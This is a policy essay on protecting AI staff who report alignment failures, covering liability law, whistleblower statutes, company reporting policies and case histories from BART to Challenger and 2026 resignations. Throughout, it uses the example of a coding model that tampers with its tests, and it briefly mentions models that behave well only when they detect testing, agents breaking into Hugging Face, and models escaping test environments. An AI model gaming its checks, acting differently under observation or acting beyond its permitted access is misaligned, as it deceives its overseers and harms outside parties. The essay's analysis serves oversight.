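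In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too, but lawsuits at least did not surge after the hospitals began admitting mistakes. The employer handled the claims and paid the compensation, so a doctor who reported an error did not have to pay for it.

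*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes a similar case for AI, arguing from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. This is plausible for a developer that acts on what it documents, but the documents create legal risk for one that doesn't. If an engineer writes that the model tampers with tests in one run out of a thousand, and her manager releases it anyway, her memo may become the best evidence against the company. A manager who foresees this may ask her to report such findings by phone instead of in writing.

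Legislators can change that incentive by making protection depend on disclosure. The RISE Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would give developers conditional immunity from civil liability for errors their AI products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them, according to its text on congress.wiki and a report by VentureBeat. The professionals would remain liable to their own clients. To keep the immunity, a developer would have to publish known failure modes and update its documentation within 30 days of discovering a new flaw. Once an engineer had reported the tampering, the company would lose its immunity if it stayed silent. But the deadline starts only when the company discovers the flaw, so the law would also need to require someone to read the logs.

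Strict liability also reduces the temptation to keep engineers ignorant of faults, because the company owes the same compensation whether or not they knew. An early warning may save the company a great deal of money, but the engineer who gives it may still need protection from a manager focused on this quarter's release.

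## Whistleblower protection: evidence from fraud cases and the law for AI staff

A whistleblower is someone, usually an employee, who reports danger or wrongdoing at an organisation to somebody who might stop it. Governments encourage whistleblowers in two ways. Whistleblower protection forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise punish them, which lowers R, what someone loses by refusing an order in the earlier condition. A reward programme pays them a share of any fine that results from their report, so they may be better off than if they had kept quiet.

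This difference matters for alignment failures because a government can't fine a company that has broken no law. If it is legal to sell a coding model that tampers with its tests, an engineer who reports the tampering can't receive a share of a fine, but a law could still protect her job.

### Rewards and the discovery of fraud

Most of the evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the frauds exposed by someone other than the company's leaders, employees exposed 17 percent, auditors about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 percent. Employees have no duty to look for fraud, but they are often present when it happens.

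Money seems to make employees more willing to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These lawsuits are common in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. Some of that gap may exist because clerks can recognise a false medical bill more easily than a false balance sheet.

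Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos avoided this problem in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by comparing federal appeals courts whose rulings made rewards under the False Claims Act easier or harder to win. Where rewards became easier to win, people filed more lawsuits, the government spent longer investigating them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, that share should have fallen.

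Rewards may also prevent fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions the SEC collects in large cases. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that were newly exposed to such rewards with companies whose employees could already earn them under state laws. They estimated that the programme reduced the probability of accounting fraud by roughly 12 to 22 percent. Such estimates are uncertain because undiscovered frauds cannot be counted. Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection against retaliation, so rewards may not explain the whole reduction.

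There is less evidence that protection works without a reward. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies protection but no payment, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees exposed a larger share of frauds afterwards. But the law's early record was so poor that it hardly tested whether protection alone works. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) attributes the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases to the Labor Department's narrow reading of the law. Many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself.

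These results apply best to an AI company that lies about its safety tests. If it lies to investors, the SEC's programme may already reward an employee who reports it. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the SEC has paid more than 2.2 billion dollars to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about 5 million dollars each. An engineer who would lose 2 million dollars of equity by reporting would need a 40 percent chance of an average award to break even, but a few enormous awards pull that average above what most recipients get.

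A reward under today's AI laws would be much smaller. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, caps penalties at 1 million dollars per violation and gives whistleblowers no share. Even a 30 percent share of the maximum penalty would be only 300,000 dollars.

### What happens to people who report

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined what happened to well-known whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists and spent up to three hours researching each one. The cases covered 1978 to 2020 and industries from energy to intelligence.

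Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. This is a range because 17 certainly did and the record was unclear for three more. Employers unjustly dismissed at least six, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 cases. If all three unclear cases involved no retaliation, a 95 percent interval for the true rate would run from about 39 to 73 percent. The sample consists of famous people whose reports succeeded. Retaliation makes a story more newsworthy, so the rate is probably lower among people whose managers quietly fixed the problem. But the sample also omits people whom retaliation silenced. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82 percent of the employees who gave their names said they had lost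 their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. That figure has a similar bias and relies on the employees' own accounts.

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had moral motives, and at least 27 percent had financial ones. Only four had used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that money is unimportant. The study also can't show how many people with equally strong consciences kept quiet.

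Before reporting, at least 43 percent of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, 47 percent faced social pressure, and 40 percent doubted that anyone would act. A law against dismissal addresses only the fear of retaliation. Even if her job is safe, an engineer who expects her warning to be ignored has little reason to give it.

### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Separate laws cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law. So an AI engineer who discovers something dangerous has to work out whether it is also illegal before relying on these protections.

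Bullock and Arnold describe a company whose tests show that a new model could carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but an employee who told the government in confidence before one might have no legal recourse if the company fired her.

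An OpenAI employee would have faced much the same problem if they had foreseen that the company's agents might break into Hugging Face during a test. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee for warning the government. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for stronger protection, but the legal point doesn't depend on that.

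The usual solution is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", whether or not the danger is illegal. US federal employees have had this protection for decades, and railway workers have a similar one for hazardous conditions. In federal employee cases, courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen, and how serious it would be.

By that standard, a model that tampers with tests in one run out of a thousand is a borderline case. The engineer knows how often the model misbehaves, but not what software it will repair next. The danger is fairly specific if customers use it to maintain a water plant's controls, but there may be no danger to public health or safety if they use it for shopping websites. A vaguer worry, such as a suspicion that the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, would be even less likely to meet the standard. Bullock and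 Arnold expect that reports of highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify.

### Kokotajlo's equity and the right to warn

Contracts can silence employees even where the law would protect them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 with nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned). Sayidali and colleagues recount that he risked losing it because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.

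Such a promise covers far more than trade secrets. According to Bullock and Arnold, OpenAI's exit agreements would have stopped former employees from criticising the company even on the basis of public facts. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. Kokotajlo therefore lost much less by refusing than he had expected, but he couldn't have known that at the time. He kept his equity because of the bad publicity, and an employee whose story attracts no reporters can't expect the same result.

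In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover only illegal activity. They asked AI companies to commit to ending non-disparagement agreements that bar criticism about risks, creating an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, tolerating open criticism, and not retaliating against people who go public after other channels fail.

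The last request is the most controversial because it would let employees decide when the other channels had failed. It also goes further than most of the proposed laws, which protect reports to officials but not to newspapers.

### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety weeks earlier. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

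The public facts do not show which account is right. A dismissal soon after a complaint is some evidence of retaliation, but companies also dismiss recent complainants for unrelated reasons. Suppose 100 employees raise safety concerns, and over the next three months their company dismisses four of them in retaliation and two for unrelated misconduct. Outsiders see six similar dismissals, and the managers have a reason to cite misconduct in every case.

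Courts deal with this uncertainty through the burden of proof. Under several federal laws, an employee has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further by presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. In the invented example, that presumption would be right in four cases out of six. The presumption would also encourage an employee who expects to lose her job for other reasons to file a report first.

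An AI company would have to keep good records to defend itself under either rule. That seems reasonable, because the company already holds the personnel files and the employee usually doesn't.

### What the laws protect

The table compares SB 53 with the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress.

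| Law | People it protects | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees |
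| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public | Supervisors, company leaders, government agencies | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, limited extra damages |
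| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| US bill | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers; certain security weaknesses | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

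Of these measures written for AI, only SB 53 is already in force, but it has the highest threshold. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The law specifically includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, so it covers alignment failures, but only those that could contribute to harm on this scale. A warning that an agent might break into one other company would probably not qualify.

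The engineer with the tampering model might do better to report that her company broke its own safety commitments. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework commits the company to reviewing training logs before a release, and managers skip the review, she can report a violation of the act without predicting how many people the model will hurt. Precise published commitments therefore give staff more legal protection, which may discourage companies from making them.

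Critics think the law protects too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The engineer who trains a model may notice its misbehaviour before the safety team does, but if her job doesn't include managing safety risks, she has to rely on California's general whistleblower law and identify a violation. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. This may help more people than the right to sue, since most employees don't want to go to court.

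*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Both states, though, had useful protections for whistleblowers before they regulated frontier models. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a danger even if it breaks no law, and Illinois amended its own law to do the same from 2025. New York also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that she reasonably believes poses such a danger. An engineer in New York who refused to approve a dangerous release would therefore have a good argument for keeping her job, even without a professional licence. However, most of the leading American AI companies are in California.

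In the European Union, a law that protects reports of illegality covers more because more is illegal. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who sees her company ignore such a risk can often report a breach of the act, where an American colleague could report only a danger. In November 2025 the EU opened a secure online tool for such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

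### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. His office lists 22 organisations that back it, from the National Whistleblower Center to consumer groups. The bill would fill the largest gap in American whistleblower law by protecting people who report serious dangers that break no law. No contract could waive the rights it creates, so an exit agreement like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo could not prevent a report to Congress or a regulator.

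The bill's central clause is weak because it protects an employee who reports a danger only if she is disclosing the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues point out that no other federal whistleblower law contains this requirement and that the bill doesn't define it. If an engineer reports that a model tampers with tests, the company could say it had already responded by adding a line to the system's instructions. She would then have to show that the response was inadequate, which might require experiments she can no longer run after losing access to the model.

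The bill would also leave out some of the people most likely to notice a failure. AI companies often let outside organisations test models before release, sometimes without paying them, and the bill would not count these evaluators as employees or contractors of the AI company. It took 12 years to close a similar gap in Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law also covered the employees of a listed company's contractors.

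More important for a professional code, the bill protects people who report but doesn't explicitly protect people who refuse an order. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who disobeys an order she reasonably believes would break federal law or a state's AI law. Even with that amendment, an engineer could lose her job for refusing to release a model that was dangerous but legal. Her job would be safer if she obeyed the order and reported it afterwards, but by then customers might already be using the model.

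Double back pay may also compensate AI staff poorly. Suppose an engineer earns 300,000 dollars a year and spends two years out of work. Double back pay would give her 1.2 million dollars, but she might also have lost 2 million dollars in shares she had not yet fully earned. Gitau and colleagues write that the law on such shares is unsettled and want the bill to mention them. They also want it to cover retaliation through a worker's immigration status.

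In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation act. The tactic was sensible because Congress passes that act every year, while few bills about AI pass. The House approved its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing it with a Senate committee's version. On 12 November Democrats were pressing to remove an unrelated measure, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). The bill's final contents were then undecided, and the whistleblower amendment was not law. If the amendment is dropped, Grassley's separate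 bill remains, but it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

A different federal law could weaken existing protection. In *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, Kelley (2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would let the federal government override state AI laws. If such a law displaced SB 53's whistleblower rules without replacing them, staff in California would again have to find a violation of some other law before they could safely report a danger.

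### What AI companies promise their staff

Companies can protect whistleblowers without waiting for Congress. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about their internal reporting policies. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered, while the Chinese company Z.ai declined.

| Company | Concerns its policy covers | Reports to outsiders that it protects | Detailed rules on retaliation |
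|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Illegality, breaches of its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress concerns | Broad protection, but its note mentions only agencies that enforce laws | Penalties for people who retaliate |
| xAI | Illegality | Reports to a competent regulator | None |
| Anthropic | The same as OpenAI, plus misleading statements about AI | Broad protection | Penalties and a procedure for investigating complaints |
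| Google DeepMind | The same as Anthropic | Broad protection | Penalties and a procedure for investigating complaints |

Three of the four policies cover dangers that break no law, so as written they are better than most American legislation. An engineer at one of those companies could report the tampering model as a credible safety concern. But none of the four companies listed specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, for an employee who suffers retaliation. The company would also be judging a complaint against itself. An employee could try to enforce the policy as a contract, but American employers usually write such policies to prevent that.

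OpenAI also told the institute that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses except in specific mutual agreements. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict what people tell the public, with exceptions for reports inside the company or to regulators. These terms improve on the ones Kokotajlo refused but fall short of the requests in the 2024 letter.

The companies supplied these answers, which describe written policies. In December 2025, Transformer criticised OpenAI's published policy for offering few specific guarantees and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company. OpenAI told the institute that staff can go to a board member or an outside party instead. Outsiders cannot tell which channel employees use, because OpenAI had not committed to publishing the number of reports or their outcomes. Such figures would be more useful than another policy.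 For instance, if thousands of employees had filed no safety reports in a year, that would suggest either that the company was unusually safe or that employees did not trust the channel.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is trying to get better evidence by anonymously surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up, and which reporting channels they know about, and it plans to publish a report. To protect respondents, AIWI lets them skip any question, including the name of their employer. It therefore has to screen out impostors indirectly, partly by asking about details that only an insider should know. The results may reveal barriers that companies have missed, but because the respondents are volunteers, the percentages won't represent the whole staff.

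Koch told Transformer that an AI company he would not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their reporting policies.

### Trade secrets and false alarms

AI companies have a legitimate reason to worry about broad protection. Details of how a company trains its models may be worth billions of dollars, and an employee could take them to a competitor and claim to be a whistleblower. Stolen model weights could also be dangerous.

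The federal bill handles this fairly well by limiting who may receive a report. An engineer could give the training logs to a regulator or a member of Congress, but the bill wouldn't protect her if she gave them to a newspaper. Since 2016, US trade secrets law has similarly given people immunity for passing secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. It therefore has the same gap for dangers that break no law. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

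If the law restricts who can receive protected reports, an employee whom officials ignore may have no other protected way to report. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure where other reporting has failed or is futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent. The first two conditions are open to dispute, because an employee who disagrees with a regulator's decision may think the regulator has failed. A narrower rule could let her reveal that a danger exists and that she has reported it, but still forbid her to publish code, weights or training methods.

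False alarms are harder to deal with. Fraud investigators can look for a forged invoice, but two competent engineers may disagree about whether a strange result shows a dangerous model or a faulty test. Rewards could make the problem worse by attracting speculative tips. Beri and Baker cite figures showing that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. They also cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort the tips, which would mean 500 to 830 tips per employee. The unrewarded tips weren't all false, since the SEC pays only when a tip leads to a large enough sanction, and cases can take years. Still, with that many tips to sort, a serious warning about an AI model could go unread until after the model's release.

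Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely succeed. Suppose the fine for breaking an AI safety law is 100 million dollars. A company that breaks the law has a 40 percent chance of being fined, and one that obeys has a 5 percent chance because of false tips. Obeying then saves the company 35 million dollars in expected fines (0.40 × 100 million − 0.05 × 100 million). If false tips succeeded often enough to raise the obeying company's chance to 20 percent, obeying would save only 20 million dollars, and some companies would stop complying.

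That argument leaves out the cost of investigating. A report that delays a release by a month could cost a leading company hundreds of millions of dollars, even if the regulator then clears the model. But a whistleblower law does not itself delay a release. It prohibits the company from punishing the employee, and officials still have to decide whether the warning justifies any action.

A government office with its own technical staff could check many warnings about alignment failures quickly. If an engineer reports that a model tampers with tests, the office could ask the company for access, give the model a few thousand broken programs to repair, and count how often it changes the tests. That takes days, while a fraud investigation can take years. This method wouldn't work for failures that appear only under rare conditions or only when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.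 To check those, the office would need the company's logs and the engineer who had read them.

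## Case reports of engineers who knew

Engineers saw several famous disasters coming, and some of these engineers belonged to professions whose codes required them to speak up. In accounts of these cases, readers can trace a single warning from the engineer who gave it to the manager who rejected it. But the accounts are a poor guide to how often warnings fail, because people write about failures and seldom hear about an engineer's quiet refusal that worked.

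Suppose 100 engineers each object to a dangerous design. Managers quietly fix 80 of the designs and overrule the other 20 engineers, and five of the unfixed designs later kill someone. If textbooks describe all five disasters but only one of the fixes, a student will read about one success in six cases, although 80 of the 100 objections succeeded.

### Three dismissals at BART

In the early 1970s the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, was preparing to run automatically controlled trains around San Francisco. Three of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, thought that the contractor was not testing the control system properly and that BART was supervising the work badly. Managers did little about the engineers' memos, so in January 1972 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a BART board member, who made them public. Hjortsvang told Gordon Friedlander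 that going to Helix was a last-ditch attempt to get the managers' attention, and that publicity was the worst possible outcome.

A consulting engineer presented the criticisms to the board in February, and the board voted ten to two to back its managers. The managers then worked out who had talked to Helix. According to the Online Ethics Center, they told the three engineers to resign or be fired, and dismissed them in early March without giving written reasons. Hjortsvang said the general manager accused them of disloyalty.

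That October, three weeks after BART opened, a faulty component sent a train the wrong speed command, and the train ran off the end of the line at Fremont into a pile of sand. The three engineers had not predicted that fault, but the accident supported their view that the system was not ready, and BART spent years modifying it.

Local members of the state society of professional engineers, an NSPE affiliate, helped the engineers and took the matter to state legislators. One of them, Roy Anderson, later asked in *Ethical professionals without support* (1974) whether engineering societies as they stood could protect engineers who put public safety first, and concluded that "the answer probably is no."

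In 1975 IEEE filed a brief supporting the engineers, who had sued BART for 885,000 dollars. IEEE argued that every engineer's employment contract contains an implied promise to protect the public, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. If a court had accepted this argument, a code could have protected an engineer's job without new legislation. But the engineers settled for a reported total of 75,000 dollars, and no court ruled on the argument. They settled partly because they had denied their involvement when managers first asked.

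The brief also came nearly three years after the dismissals. *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics* notes that IEEE supported members in three major cases, each time after their employers had fired them. Such support may help an engineer recover some money, but it can't reassure her much while she is deciding whether to speak.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly knew much more precisely what might go wrong. He worked at Morton Thiokol on the space shuttle's booster rockets, which had rubber O-rings sealing the joints between their sections. In cold weather the rings stiffened and could let hot gas escape. Six months before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly wrote a memo warning his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order" that would kill people (Ethics Alarms, 2012).

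On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the temperature at the coldest earlier launch. Temperatures were forecast to fall well below freezing that night. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion in which Lund changed his mind. Boisjoly later complained that the managers had reversed a sound recommendation "without one shred of supporting data", according to GlobalSpec. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

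The engineers' data were incomplete. The worst leak had followed the coldest launch, but gas had also leaked on a warm day, so they could not say at what temperature a joint would fail. Boisjoly objected that the managers wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, when they normally wanted proof that a launch was safe. An engineer who finds a model tampering with tests in one run out of a thousand would be in the same position if her managers asked her to prove that the model would harm a customer.

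Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so his boss in Utah signed it instead. If NASA had accepted only the signature of the engineer at the site, McDonald might have stopped the launch.

Nobody seems to have cited a code during the call, and a code probably could not have added anything more that night. Under NSPE's rule, an overruled engineer would go to the client or another authority, but NASA was both Thiokol's client and the government agency in charge of the launch, and it had just heard the warning. The civil engineers' society, ASCE (2013), later judged Thiokol's senior managers by the public-safety clause of its own code. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly drew on a 1967 article by Adolph Ackerman, published by the IEEE, for his own account of an engineer's duties.

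Boisjoly and McDonald told a presidential commission what had happened, and people both praised and condemned them for it. Boisjoly left Thiokol and spent his last years giving workshops and lectures on workplace ethics, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*. Thiokol demoted McDonald but, under pressure from members of Congress, later put him in charge of redesigning the joint. The shuttle flew again with the redesigned joint in 1988.

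### Objections inside Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions software, like the tampering model, passed tests without doing what the testers wanted. But people had designed it to do this, so it was a fraud rather than an alignment failure.

According to the statement of facts Volkswagen agreed with the US Justice Department in 2017, engineers objected to the software in autumn 2006, and their supervisors supported them. They took the objection to a more senior manager, who decided that November to keep the software and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. Apparently none of them told a regulator.

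Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Californian regulators were already pressing for an explanation when, in August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told them that the cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted the cheating two weeks later, and then had to repair or buy back hundreds of thousands of cars in the United States.

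Germany's association of engineers, VDI, had adopted ethical principles in 2002 that put public welfare above private interests. They mentioned refusing to cooperate or alerting the public as options in a serious conflict. The principles don't seem to have played any part in the affair.

James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software from the beginning, pleaded guilty to conspiracy. In August 2017 a federal judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. His lawyer blamed misguided loyalty to his employer. It isn't clear whether Liang was among those who objected in 2006, but an early objection is a weak defence for someone who then continues the work.

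Even the prospect of prison did not stop the team at Volkswagen. In 2006 an engineer there would have had to weigh the possibility of a trial against immediate pressure from a manager. Regulators could have changed that calculation more easily by testing cars on the road from the start than by asking for longer sentences.

### LeMessurier and the Citicorp tower

Textbooks often present William LeMessurier as an engineer who did the right thing. He was the structural engineer for the 59-storey Citicorp Center in New York, which stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, the year after the tower opened, a student's question led him to recheck the effect of winds striking it diagonally. He also learned that the builders had bolted joints he had expected them to weld. He concluded that if a power cut disabled the machine that damped the tower's sway, a storm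 strong enough to topple the building might come once in 16 years.

LeMessurier considered keeping quiet, but told the architect's lawyers, the insurers, Citicorp and city officials. Welders worked at night for about two months to strengthen the joints, and his insurers paid Citicorp 2 million dollars. His career didn't suffer. In Joe Morgenstern's 1995 New Yorker article about the case, LeMessurier said that engineers owe society some self-sacrifice in return for a licence and the respect that comes with it. He is the only engineer in these cases who gave a licence as a reason for his conduct, though he did so 17 years later.

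In 2002 Eugene Kremer, an architecture professor, pointed out that LeMessurier and Citicorp had misled the public about the repairs, so people who lived and worked nearby could not decide for themselves whether to stay. The secrecy also kept other engineers from learning from the mistake. In 2019 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recalculated the wind loads and found that diagonal winds were less severe than LeMessurier had thought. The danger may therefore have been much smaller than he believed, though he was still right to act on the calculation he had.

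LeMessurier had several advantages over the others. He ran his own firm, so no manager could overrule him, and Citicorp wanted its headquarters to be safe. He also knew he could reliably fix the joints by welding them. Few AI engineers have that much control over a product or a repair that dependable.

### Google staff and Project Maven

The best-known refusal at an AI company was collective. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with machine learning through Project Maven. About 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

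The letter appealed to Google's own values and its old motto, "Don't be evil", not to the ACM or IEEE codes. According to Bloomberg, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused around the same time to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military work, and Google postponed the feature. This largely fits Davis's theory, since Google could not easily replace nine respected engineers who had agreed to refuse together.

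The effect on the technology was smaller. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The staff had objected to the software's purpose, and nobody claimed that it was malfunctioning, so the case is only weak evidence of how a company would treat a report of an alignment failure.

### Resignations in autumn 2026

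Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that appears in full in Revkin (2026), *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but were racing to build superhuman AI first because they believed no one else would do it responsibly. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

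Senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

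Boisjoly had warned about a joint that Thiokol could test and redesign, while Coxon warned about the direction of a whole industry, and no disciplinary board could check that warning against the facts. Some outsiders reject the warning's premise. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. Marks offered more concrete evidence, citing models that had already broken out of test environments and into real companies.

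David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI was closer to everyday engineering. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He resigned with an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that finding problems after release and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

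OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. But Robinson had said that new rules alone would not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Because Robinson had helped write OpenAI's rules, this judgement is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix such a company with a written code.

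None of these people seems to have relied on a professional code. Coxon's post does not mention one. Neither does *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), which explains Benton's move from Anthropic to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Press reports on Robinson's essay mention power plants and airports but no code. ACM's clause against deploying systems with unpredictable risks would have suited all three arguments, but the three writers probably left it out because their colleagues would not have felt bound by it.

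It is doubtful whether the resignations changed any model. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2025), and Robinson made much the same complaint more than two years later. A July 2026 letter may have had more effect. In it, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for ways to slow automated AI development. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response, though they were also investigating their models' unauthorised actions at the time.

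In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed the company's own safety tests. The people who ran those tests reported the result honestly, and others accepted it, but the public knows far less about them than about Robinson.

### Doubts about models that nobody has released

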